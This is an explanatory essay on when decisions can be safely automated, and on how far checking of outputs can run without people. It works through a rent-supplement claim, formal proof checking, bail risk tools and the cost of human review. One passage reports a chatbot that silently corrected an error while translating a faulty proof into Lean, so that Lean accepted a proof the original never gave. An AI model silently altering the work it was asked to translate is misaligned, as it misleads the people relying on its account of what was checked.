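# Verifiability as a condition for automating decisions, and how far oversight can run without people

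## What it means to verify a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide individual cases that an official or professional would otherwise decide. Governments and companies use it for benefit claims, credit applications, recruitment and medical diagnosis. The software may be a machine-learning model or a few hundred lines of fixed rules. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts both as automated decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) took the same view in *FSOR Appendix B*, where it rejected a request to put AI back into its definition.

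The verification condition, a proposed limit on automation, allows people to automate a decision only if they can verify its outputs. Its strictness depends on what "verify" means, and people use the word for quite different activities.

An automated decision is one that takes effect without a person having judged that particular case. It still counts as automated if a person wrote the rules and tested the software, or if a clerk clicks "approve" on whatever appears. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for cases where people simply follow a system's recommendations, and advises organisations to treat a system that staff rely on heavily as if it ran on its own.

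Verification means establishing, by a check that could have failed, that an output is correct or meets a stated standard. A check that every output would pass provides no information. The definition includes "a stated standard" because some decisions have no correct answer apart from the rules that govern them. Engineers define the word similarly. NIST's glossary entry *verification*, from the US standards agency, repeats the international definition, which requires objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Under that definition, an output can't be verified until someone has specified a requirement.

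Human review means that a person with the power to change the outcome examines the case. California's rules, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

### An invented benefit claim

Suppose that Ruth, who lives with her son, applies for a rent supplement. The scheme sets a monthly income limit of $1,800 for a household of two and pays 40% of the gap between the household's income and that limit. It adds a flat $150 if the household is in "hardship", a word that the rules do not define. Ruth declares an income of $1,450. She adds that she pays for her mother's care in cash and has fallen behind on the heating. The software reads her form, finds hardship, and awards

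0.40 × (1,800 − 1,450) + 150 = 140 + 150 = $290 a month.

Anyone can redo that arithmetic by hand, but checking the income figure requires something from outside the form, such as the employer's payroll return. No record settles whether Ruth is in hardship, so somebody has to weigh her circumstances.

### Explanation, plausibility and validation

The software might attach a stated rationale (the reasons a person or system gives for a decision) to the award, such as "Income below the limit; care costs indicate hardship." Ruth would need something like this to appeal. But the sentence would read the same if the income figure were wrong. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let someone check the answer.

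A result can also be verified without being explained, and some extreme examples come from mathematics in 2026. After OpenAI's AI settled a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but could learn very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A month later OpenAI released 372 more results, some with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, Aaronson remarked in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the results yet.

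Plausibility is weaker than either. An award of $290 looks about right for a household a little under the limit. So would $254, which is the correct award if the payroll return shows $1,540 and somebody swapped two digits on the form. An officer who glances at the form and sees nothing surprising has done a kind of check, but one that would almost never catch the swapped digits.

Validation is harder to tell apart from verification, because it also involves testing. In engineering, according to NIST's glossary entry *validation*, it means confirming that a product meets the requirements for a specific intended use. An agency might run its software on 2,000 old claims, find that 98% of the awards are correct, and release it. The test provides evidence about the whole class of outputs, but Ruth's claim was not among the 2,000. If the rate holds over the next 50,000 claims, about 1,000 awards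 will be wrong, and the test does not show which ones. Finding them requires verifying each output individually.

The rate may also change over time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) asked language models to apply rules with nested exceptions ("required unless B, unless C overrides B"). On a set of insurance questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% in March 2026 and 100% in April, with the same prompt, test software and model name, and no new version number. All three work for a company that builds a competing rule engine, so they have a reason to stress this point, but the point doesn't depend on their product. The score improved this time, but a user who relied on the March test had no assurance that the next change would also be an improvement.

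### Why checking can be easier than deciding

Fok and Weld illustrate the difference in effort with a maze. To work out from scratch whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, a person has to explore corridors and back out of dead ends, perhaps all of them. If the answer "yes" comes with a highlighted path, the person only has to follow it and check that it crosses no wall. The path is a certificate, which is extra information that comes with an answer and makes the answer quick to check.

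Graph colouring, their other example, shows how wide the gap between finding a solution and checking one can be. The task is to give every dot in a network one of three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A network of 50 dots has 3<sup>50</sup> possible colourings, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Checking a proposed colouring only requires comparing the two dots on each line, so a network with 120 lines takes 120 comparisons.

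Good algorithms skip most of the candidates, but no known algorithm solves this problem in polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Fok and Weld call the search exponential, but that description is now dated. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT, a closely related problem about logical formulas, that takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, as the Czech site Root.cz reported in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

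NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can also solve all of these problems in polynomial time, and it was still open in late November 2026. That month Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue, VP≠VNP, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, as Aaronson (2026) explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. So the best known methods leave a gap between solving and checking, but nobody has proved that the gap must exist.

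The advantage also applies mainly to "yes" answers. If the software answers "no", a highlighted path that runs into a wall proves nothing, since another path may get through. Some "no" answers have certificates. In a maze on paper, an unbroken wall separating the entrance from the exit proves that there is no way through, and four dots all joined to one another show that three colours are too few. But many networks that cannot be coloured with three colours contain no such simple obstacle, and no known kind of short certificate covers them all. Claims that something is the best have a similar problem, since a path through the maze does not show that no shorter one exists.

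Ruth's claim is lopsided in the same way. One bank statement can show that she has undeclared income. To show that she has none, the agency would have to search every account and every employer, and it might still miss cash work. For hardship, neither answer has a proof nearly as easy to check as the highlighted path.

### Formal, empirical and institutional checks

Checks can be formal, empirical or institutional, depending on what they rest on. This division follows *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026).

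A formal check applies fixed rules to symbols and gives a definite answer. Proof checkers such as Lean work this way, as does the rule that computes Ruth's $140. Type checkers do too, rejecting code that, say, adds a date to a name. Real benefit law is often regular enough to be checked this way. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for statutes, describes a translation of the whole French family benefits computation, which rests on 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. Comparing the translation with an existing program for the same benefits revealed a discrepancy.

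*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) applies the idea to the reasons California counties give for food-benefit decisions. In one case, a county ended a single person's benefits because of excess income. The person had $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance, for a total of $2,678.41, which was above the $2,082 limit. A logic solver confirmed that the stated reason was consistent with the law and the outcome. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the regulation involved. A reversed outcome is an easy error to catch, so the test is weak evidence that the solver would catch subtler ones. The solver also accepted the income figures in the hearing record without checking them. A contradiction discredits only the explanation,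 and the decision may still be right for a reason the county didn't write down.

The weak point of any formal check is the translation into symbols. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that Lean may verify a different theorem from the one the author intended. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show a related problem with school algebra. They wrote a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). A chatbot asked to put the proof into Lean silently corrected the error, and Lean accepted the result. The check established that the statement is true, but not that the original proof was valid.

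People cannot make up for this by reading everything. The Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines, as Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person can still read the statement that the code proves. For Ruth, the equivalent is the rule as the programmers wrote it. If the statute treats an adult son as a separate household and the program does not, the program will produce the wrong award even if its arithmetic is correct. Simpson and colleagues similarly say that their own engine moves the uncertainty into the writing of the rules, where people can audit it.

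An empirical check compares outputs with observations. For Ruth's income, the observation is the payroll return, and the check is only as reliable as that return, which may be late or leave out cash wages. Trials, samples and the tracking of later outcomes are also empirical, but they measure an error rate for a class of decisions. Konrad and colleagues also put software test suites in this group, which makes sense because a test suite runs the program only on the inputs that someone thought to include. Outcome tracking works only if the correct answer eventually becomes known. Next year's tax return may show what Ruth earned, but no later event will establish whether she was in hardship in March, although an eviction would suggest it.

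The remaining checks are institutional: appeal, audit and professional review. Psychologists who study group decisions separate problems with a demonstrably correct answer from "judgmental" tasks, which have none, and assessing hardship is a judgmental task. An appeal panel can still verify that the decision took the care costs into account, that it followed the scheme's guidance, and that Ruth had a chance to reply. Each of these is a stated standard that the decision could have failed to meet. The panel cannot show that its own view of Ruth's hardship is correct, and a second panel might see her differently. Appeals also reach only the cases that people bring. Ruth will contest a refusal but probably not an overpayment, so auditors have to find the overpayments.

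### Degrees of human involvement

Any of these checks may involve a lot of human work or none. The usual arrangements range from having a person approve every case to having no person involved.

| Arrangement | When a person examines Ruth's claim | Is the decision automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | Before any money moves | No, provided the officer really judges it |
| Review afterwards | After the payments start | Yes, until the review |
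| Samples | Only if the agency happens to draw her claim | Yes |
| Escalation only | Only if the software passes it on | Yes, unless the software passes it on |
| None | Never | Yes |

The EDPS concentrates on oversight before a decision takes effect, because at that point a person can still prevent the harm. A later review can correct Ruth's award, but if she was refused at first, she may have missed a month's rent by then.

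Escalation means passing a case from the machine to a person. In an EDPS example very close to Ruth's, a welfare system should alert an operator when income records conflict with the declared income, or when a claimant reports hardship without documents. The EDPS also warns against assuming that systems will do this unprompted, since many have no way to recognise a case they cannot handle. Under escalation, people see only the cases the software sends them, so if nothing flags the swapped digits, no officer learns that Ruth's income was in question.

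The last row of the table covers two situations. In one, no person or software checks the awards. In the other, an automated checker does. An automated checker is software, with or without AI, that accepts, rejects or escalates another system's outputs. Unsupervised oversight is oversight by automated checkers with no person examining the individual cases. It belongs at the "none" end of the scale, while a checker that escalates cases to people belongs one row up. People may still write the checker's rules, set its thresholds and read its monthly totals. For Ruth's claim, such a checker could recompute the $290 and query the payroll return within seconds. It could also compare one program's judgement of hardship with another's.

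## The argument for automating only what can be verified

The verification condition is a claim about which tasks people should hand over to AI. It is easy to confuse with another claim about verifiability, a prediction about which tasks AI will take over soonest.

### A prediction and a rule

The best-known version of the prediction is in *Verifiability*, a November 2025 essay by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy writes that programmers in the 1980s could automate whatever they could specify, such as typing and bookkeeping. Developers now train a neural network by scoring its attempts, so progress is fastest on tasks that the network can practise. Such a task has to be resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). Karpathy thinks this explains why AI advances quickly in mathematics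 and code but lags in creative and strategic work. Jason Wei proposes a similar law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which states that the ease of training AI for a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

Neither claim is about what should be automated. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach writes that Karpathy thinks everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order. Karpathy also sets a low bar for "verifiable". One of his examples is the amount of time people spend watching videos. Software can measure that to the second and train on it, but the measurement doesn't show that any of the videos were worth watching.

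The prediction that AI will automate what can be verified can easily lead to the rule that it should automate only that. In a comment on Karpathy's essay, the publisher O'Reilly describes the case of Tim Bray, a programmer who read his own AI-generated biography and found subtle errors that nobody else would have detected. Karpathy's essay doesn't address whether a checker would have to contact Bray before approving the text, or whether AI should do this kind of work at all. A task may be hard to train AI to do but harmless to delegate, or the reverse.

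*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets out a framework for passing tasks among AI agents and people, in which delegation is "contingent upon the outcome having precise verification". If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system should keep splitting it into smaller ones. *DelegateEval* (2026) extends this approach to evaluating whole platforms for AI agents.

Splitting separates the checkable parts of Ruth's claim from the rest, but hardship stays a matter of judgement however finely the software divides it.

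### The premises and three strengths of the condition

The argument for the rule runs as follows:

1. Anyone who delegates a consequential decision needs adequate grounds for trusting the result.
2. When the delegate is a machine, only verification of its outputs supplies those grounds.
3. For some decisions, nobody can verify the outputs.
4. So nobody should automate those decisions.

How much this rules out depends on what "verify the outputs" demands. There are at least three versions:

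- **The case-by-case condition:** someone can check every single output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* has this version in mind. Ruth's $140 meets it.
- **The class condition:** someone can establish how often outputs of this kind are wrong, even without knowing which ones. A test on 2,000 old claims could meet it.
- **The reversal condition:** errors come to light while someone can still undo them. An overpayment that shows up in next year's tax return may meet it. A refusal that costs Ruth her flat does not.

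The reversal condition is independent of the class condition. Knowing a system's error rate doesn't make its errors reversible, and a new system with no record may still be safe to try if every mistake is found within a week.

All three versions concern what someone is able to check, but that ability gives no grounds for trust unless some checking happens. The economist Christian Catalini and others have modelled the separate question of how much checking is worth paying for.

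### Low stakes

The word "consequential" limits which decisions the first premise covers. Konrad and colleagues would allow a model to do low-stakes drafting but prohibit the same model from diagnosing patients on its own. Nobody needs to know a music service's error rate before letting it pick songs, because listeners can skip a dull one.

However, the stakes can depend on which way the software errs. If it wrongly finds that Ruth is in hardship, the scheme loses $150 a month, but if it wrongly finds that she isn't, she may lose her home. An agency could therefore let software grant the $150 and send every possible refusal to an officer. The small losses still add up. If 5% of 50,000 claimants get the money wrongly, the scheme loses 2,500 × $150, or $375,000 a month. But the agency can work out the worst case in advance, because the scheme's rules cap each award. Low stakes are a good reason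 not to verify when something outside the software limits what any one output can do.

### Track records

The second premise, that only verification of outputs gives grounds for trusting a machine, is weaker. People rely on many things they neither understand nor can check case by case. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Understanding has sometimes been a worse guide than testing. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false.

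The philosophical version of this objection is computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, note that a large computer simulation takes more steps than any person could survey. If justified belief required surveying them all, nobody could justifiably believe the result. They therefore adapt Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In Goldman's example, a good cup from an espresso machine makes another good cup likely only if the machine is reliable, since otherwise the first was luck. Likewise, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation yields true results most of the time.

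What shows that it does? Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation: engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements.
- Robustness: researchers build quite different models and see whether they agree. In their example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individuals and the other of populations linked by travel, agreed closely on its timing, though the second had 5% to 10% more of the population affected.
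- The history of methods that worked or failed elsewhere.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

If Durán and Formanek are right, the second premise is false on the case-by-case reading. It holds almost unchanged on the class reading, because the strongest of the four sources consists of checks that the simulation could have failed. They also require the checks themselves to be reliable, since a simulation fed by a faulty random-number generator proves nothing. They admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

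A track record also covers only the conditions in which it was built up. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that many models do very well in training and then fail in use, and it holds developers and authorities responsible for showing that a model is reliable. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends reliabilism to machine learning and treats reliability as a propensity, meaning how the system would perform over an appropriate range of cases, which may differ from how it has performed so far. Reliability may also vary from place to place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched, or nearly matched, the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

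A system's record on one task may not carry over even to a similar one. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI made consultants more productive on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task, those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. A system's record may also not hold after an update, because it describes the old version. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that reliabilism can't yet settle disagreements between a person and a system. The reliabilist advice is to defer to whichever of them is more reliable.

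The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes a paper that adopts computational reliabilism but concedes that justified trust in an output may not justify acting on it, so people should stay involved. A 98% chance that Ruth's income is over the limit might be enough for a reasonable belief, but not enough for stopping her rent money. The 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* similarly finds a compelling case against autonomous black-box algorithms, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations.

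### The licensed surgeon

Nobody has access to a surgeon's mental processes, and patients let her operate anyway. Konrad and colleagues observe that she earns this trust through examinations and supervised practice, and keeps it because others monitor her results, can sue her and can take away her licence. They want a comparable regime for AI, attached to a specific use rather than to a model in general. Their standard, Verification Coverage, has six components:

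| Component | What a deployment needs |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Actual use stays inside the authorised domain |
| Verifier strength | Formal, empirical or institutional checks on the outputs |
| Monitoring | A way to detect failures and drift after release |
| Accountability | A named actor who is responsible |
| Contestability | Reasons and an appeal for the people affected |
| Revocation | Triggers for withdrawal, set in advance |

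Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and 0 if not. The overall score is the minimum of the six, so authorisation is withheld if any component scores 0. This rule is severe. A 2024 review that the paper cites found that the documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a prospective study for monitoring after release. If the rule required such a study, it would block the other 630.

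Konrad and colleagues answer the objection that some fields have no verifier by saying that the rule is meant to restrict automation in those fields. Under the rule, software in such a field may still advise a named, accountable person, but it may not make consequential decisions by itself.

The standard is looser than the minimum rule makes it look. Institutional checks count as verifiers, so a scheme with an appeal panel could arguably score 1 for its hardship decisions, even though a second panel might disagree with the first. None of the six components measures the error rate, so software with a monitoring plan, a named owner and a working appeal route might score 1 on all six and still be wrong in one case out of five. Konrad and colleagues treat a pass as permission to consider a deployment, which leaves open what error rate is acceptable.

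The comparison with surgeons is also imperfect, because a flaw in a program recurs in every hospital that installs it and so can harm more patients than one surgeon's bad habit. But a hospital can test a program on 10,000 old cases before using it on a patient. The analogy therefore supports licensing software on evidence about a class of outputs, but software should require more evidence than a surgeon does.

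### Passing a check against the wrong standard

In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a neural network to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Durán uses their work to show what accuracy leaves out. The dataset had over 1,850 photos, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network reached an AUC of 0.954, meaning that, given one photo from each group, it ranks them correctly about 95% of the time. Durán reads the figure as the share of faces classified correctly, which is a different quantity. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and trained the network again, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photos.

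Durán objects that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal based on their facial traits, however well the outputs match the labels. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that photos don't record.

A successful check is only as good as the standard it uses, and testing more outputs won't show that the standard is right. Suppose a program agrees with officers' past hardship decisions 99% of the time. If the officers routinely ignored the cost of caring for a parent, that agreement confirms that the program ignores it too. This doesn't refute the verification condition, which makes verification necessary for automation but not sufficient.

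### The human alternative

The conclusion that a machine shouldn't decide rests on an unstated assumption that someone else can decide on better grounds. Yet someone has to judge whether Ruth is in hardship, and an officer's judgement is no easier to verify than a program's. If the verifiability condition applied to people too, nobody could decide her claim.

Where researchers can compare people with algorithms, people often do worse. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an experiment in which laypeople predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm did. They got nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people on the three other datasets they tried. The gap was especially wide when participants got no immediate feedback on their answers, which is closer to how judges work.

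Where no such comparison is possible, people still have one advantage. A program makes the same mistake in every similar case, while two hundred officers make different mistakes and can expose some of them by disagreeing. This is a matter of degree, since officers who trained together may share a bias. There are also reasons to want a human decision that are unrelated to error.

The first premise therefore has to be comparative. Someone who delegates a decision needs reason to think the result will be at least as good as what the available alternative would produce.

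### Bail

More than a million US defendants a year go through algorithmic risk assessment before trial, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026). Courts want to know whether a defendant would come back for trial if released, but they find out only about the people they release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty, in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes, and the observed cases are not a random sample. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it arises far beyond criminal justice, wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. Medicine has a version of it too. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, which was true because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care.

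Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, show how much depends on the missing outcomes. They took 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. Among defendants who were denied bail, 0.01% failed to appear, typically because of an escape or a death. That figure reveals nothing about what they would have done if free. The researchers then trained three types of model to predict non-appearance, treating the detained defendants in five ways:

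- assume that they would all have appeared;
- assume that none of them would have;
- leave them out;
- leave them out, but give extra weight to released defendants who were unlikely to be released;
- give each one an outcome based on the most similar released defendants.

Each of the five methods rests on an assumption that nobody can verify, and the choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice among the three types of model did. Defendants can hardly contest the result, because nobody can prove what they would have done if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the problem gets worse when judges see facts that the records lack. Two defendants with similar records may then differ in the very fact that led a judge to detain one of them.

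A court can put limits on how often detained defendants would have missed their court dates, even though it never observes those outcomes. Suppose that a strict judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 people, of whom 70 fail to appear. If everyone had been released, the failure rate would have been between 7%, if all the other 300 had appeared, and 37%, if none had. Suppose also that the court assigns cases at random, and that a lenient judge with 1,000 comparable cases releases 900 people, of whom 108 fail to appear. Only 100 outcomes are now missing, so the rate must be between 10.8% and 20.8%. Because the two groups are comparable, the same range applies to the strict judge's cases. The strict judge's 300 detainees would therefore have produced between 38 and 138 failures, a rate of 13% to 46%, compared with a possible range of 0% to 100% without the lenient judge's cases.

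*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) derives bounds from differences between judges and tightens them with further assumptions. One assumption is that people whom judges would release only under a more lenient policy are, on average, riskier than those already released but less risky than those judges would never release. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates similar bounds for the worst outcomes and identifies which missing outcomes are most worth collecting. A lender can collect them by approving some loans it would normally refuse, but a court would have to release people it believes to be dangerous.

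Randomised trials are of limited help. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses an experiment in Wisconsin on giving judges a risk score. When a judge required cash bail, it was still unknown what would have happened had the judge released the defendant instead, and the score never decided a case alone. The experiment could therefore compare judges who had the score with judges who didn't, but it couldn't directly test automation.

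A "high risk" flag is also less likely to be right when the outcome is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* explains that how often a flag is right depends on this rarity and on how well the flag separates people who will have the outcome from those who won't. Say that 2% of released defendants would be arrested for a violent felony, and that a tool flags 60% of those and 15% of the rest. Among 10,000 people it flags 120 correctly and 1,470 incorrectly, so the flag is right 7.5% of the time. To be right half the time, the tool would have to flag people who would be arrested at 49 times the rate of those who wouldn't. The widely quoted AUC doesn't directly show the rate at which a tool flags each group or how often its flags are right.

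Automated detention therefore does badly on all three versions of the condition. No later event reveals that a particular detention was unnecessary, the error rate can at best be estimated as a range, and nobody can give back the weeks in jail. These problems are a reason to treat release and detention differently, not to prefer judges, whose detentions are just as hard to verify. Every release eventually produces an outcome, and the records of lenient judges provide some evidence in advance. If a court let software release people but left every detention to a judge, it would automate only the decisions it can learn from.

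### Forecasts that take decades to resolve

Suppose a town sets the height of its sea wall using a program's forecast of the sea level in 2066. Nobody can check the forecast before then. This delay hardly matters for daily weather forecasts, because each can be checked the next day and a model soon has thousands of tests, but a model that forecasts forty years ahead has almost none. Even forecasts for a hundred towns wouldn't provide a hundred independent tests, because the same warming ocean will largely determine the sea level in all of them.

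Climate modellers can start a simulation from the conditions of 1980 and compare its results with what happened next, although its designers already knew what happened. They can also check whether different models agree. Durán and Formanek concede that data for validating climate simulations are scarce, so the justification comes largely from expert knowledge. This is awkward for their argument because they consider expert knowledge weak on its own.

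As with detention, acting on a forecast can make it impossible to check. If a program predicts that a bridge will fail by 2040 and the owner repairs it, nobody learns whether the program was right.

The reversal condition is more useful here, because the town can change its decision even though it can't find out any sooner whether the forecast is right. It could build a lower wall on foundations strong enough for a higher one and revisit the height every five years against the measured sea level. Software could reasonably make those adjustments, since each error would show up while there was still time to add a metre. The foundations are a one-off commitment. Having a person choose them doesn't make the forecast any more certain, but the choice also depends on how much safety the town should buy, which a forecast can't settle.

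### The condition that survives

The case-by-case condition is too strict, since it would rule out most of medicine. Under a version that withstands the objections, an institution may automate a consequential decision only if tests show that the software does at least as well as the available alternative in that particular use. The tests must be ones the software could have failed, and the institution must be able to defend the standard it used. If only actual use can provide this evidence, the institution may go ahead only where it will discover errors in time to undo them.

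When nobody can measure how well either the software or the person does, the software hasn't met the condition, so the decision stays with the person. The burden of proof is on the software, even without evidence that people decide better, because a program repeats its mistakes in every similar case.

Under this version, software may calculate Ruth's $140 and compare her declared income with the payroll return. It may also grant her the $150 for hardship if an officer reviews the file soon afterwards and can stop the payments, but it may not refuse her it.

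## What checking costs and who bears it

People may leave a verifiable output unchecked because checking takes time and somebody has to pay for it. An officer could compare Ruth's declared income with the payroll return, but other claims would wait meanwhile. Software makes this problem worse because it can produce decisions far faster than people can check them.

### Which checks are worth paying for

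*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models automation and checking as separate choices. A firm automates a task when a machine does it for less than a person's wage. It has a person check the result when the check costs less than the firm is willing to pay. Karpathy's prediction about which tasks AI will take over soonest concerns only the choice to automate.

The machine's cost for task *i* is

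c<sub>A</sub>(i) = H<sub>i</sub> / [K<sub>C</sub> × (A + K<sub>IP</sub>)]

H<sub>i</sub> is the task's "information entropy", roughly how much a machine has to measure to do the task well. K<sub>C</sub> is computing power, A is public knowledge, and K<sub>IP</sub> is private knowledge, such as a firm's own records. More computing power or knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate.

The cost of having a person check the output is

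c<sub>H</sub>(i) = w × t<sub>fb</sub>(i) / S<sub>nm</sub>

Here w is the wage, t<sub>fb</sub>(i) is the time until the outcome is known, and S<sub>nm</sub> is the checker's experience. Experience lowers the cost because a veteran can often predict the outcome without waiting for it. But veterans also earn more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, each check costs more.

The firm automates task i if c<sub>A</sub>(i) < w and checks the output if c<sub>H</sub>(i) < B. B is the verification budget, the most the firm will pay to check one output. m<sub>A</sub> is the share of all tasks that meet the first condition, and m<sub>H</sub> is the share that meet the second. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, Δm = m<sub>A</sub> − m<sub>H</sub>, the measurability gap.

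Suppose a benefits agency has three tasks, each taking an officer an hour at a wage of $40. The agency will pay up to $20 for a check. Its officers have an experience level of 5, compared with 1 for a novice, and K<sub>C</sub> × (A + K<sub>IP</sub>) is 100.

| Task | H<sub>i</sub> | Machine's cost | Time until the truth is known | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate an award | 10 | $0.10 | 15 minutes | $2 |
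| Predict whether a tenant will miss rent in the next six months | 200 | $2 | 1,000 working hours | $8,000 |
| Visit a home to see who lives there | 30,000 | $300 | 2 hours | $16 |

The agency automates the first two tasks, and it can afford to check the first and third. Both shares are two thirds, so the gap is zero. Nobody checks the rent predictions, but the home visit offsets them because it is cheap to check and too expensive to automate. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks can even make the gap negative. The share that matters is the tasks that are cheap enough to automate but too expensive to check, which is one third here. They write it as m<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>v</sub>, the share of tasks cheap enough to automate minus the share cheap enough to both automate and check.

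If computing power grows tenfold, the machine's cost for a home visit falls to $30 and the agency automates home visits too, but checking gets no cheaper. Suppose new officers then get less practice because software does the routine work, and average experience falls by half. Checking a home visit now costs $32, which is over the budget, so two of the three tasks run unchecked. Catalini and colleagues call this loss of practice the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, experience settles at (T<sub>m</sub> + T<sub>sim</sub>)/d, where T<sub>m</sub> is time spent on routine work, T<sub>sim</sub> is time spent on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which skills fade. An agency that automates routine work therefore has to pay for training to keep its checkers competent.

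Catalini and colleagues reach $8,000 by counting the whole wait for the outcome, though nobody would spend 1,000 hours checking a rent prediction. They count the wait because someone has to answer for the outcome while an error might still be hidden. That makes sense for a firm that guarantees its work. An agency that only wants to know how often its predictions were right could look up the rent records after six months for a few dollars, but it couldn't cheaply find out whether a prediction was right before acting on it.

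The model is theoretical, and its curves are illustrations rather than estimates. Its most useful part is the budget, B, because it depends on who bears the harm. Suppose one decision in 20 is wrong and each error does $400 of damage. A check that caught every error would be worth $20 per decision to an agency that bore all of the damage, but only $2 to an agency that bore a tenth of it. With a budget of $2, even the recalculation would go unchecked, because its cost would no longer be below the budget. Catalini and colleagues write that the budget collapses where penalties are weak or the harm is spread thinly.

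### How much output a person still has to read

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much checking AI tools leave for people. The test covered six kinds of paperwork from financial firms, including extracting the terms of a fund, screening names against a list and reconciling account balances. Ahuja ran four language models on each kind, three times each, in three set-ups:

- The plain tool simply did the task.
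- The citing tool also quoted a source passage for each item, stated its confidence, and declined to answer where the document gave no support.
- The self-verifying tool did all of this, then reread its output against the source and corrected it.

That made 72 combinations and 5,093 scored items. In 57 combinations, the tool got everything right on at least one run of one case, which is all a demonstration shows. Only 32 met Ahuja's standard for regular use, which requires 99% accuracy, identical answers to identical inputs, genuine citations, and stated confidence that helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration, 22 were not accurate enough, and three were accurate enough but gave different answers when Ahuja repeated an input.

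Ahuja then calculated what share of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to at most 1% of items. The reviewer would start with the items to which the tool assigned the lowest confidence and stop at a cut-off.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Share to review | Time taken | Combinations that stayed within the error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 9.7 seconds | 20 of 20 |
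| Citing | 94.8% | 49% | 11.9 seconds | 17 of 20 |
| Self-verifying | 94.8% | 44% | 22.1 seconds | 16 of 20 |

The plain tool was slightly more accurate than the others, but reviewers had no basis for skipping any item. The citing tool made no fewer errors, but it halved the reviewing by indicating where they were likely to be. Self-verification took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool and saved only a little more reviewing than the citing tool. Self-verification broke the error limit in 4 of 20 combinations and the citing tool in 3 of 20, so the two hardly differ on this point, although Ahuja calls self-verification the only set-up that broke the limit. A firm that must never exceed the limit would still have to review everything.

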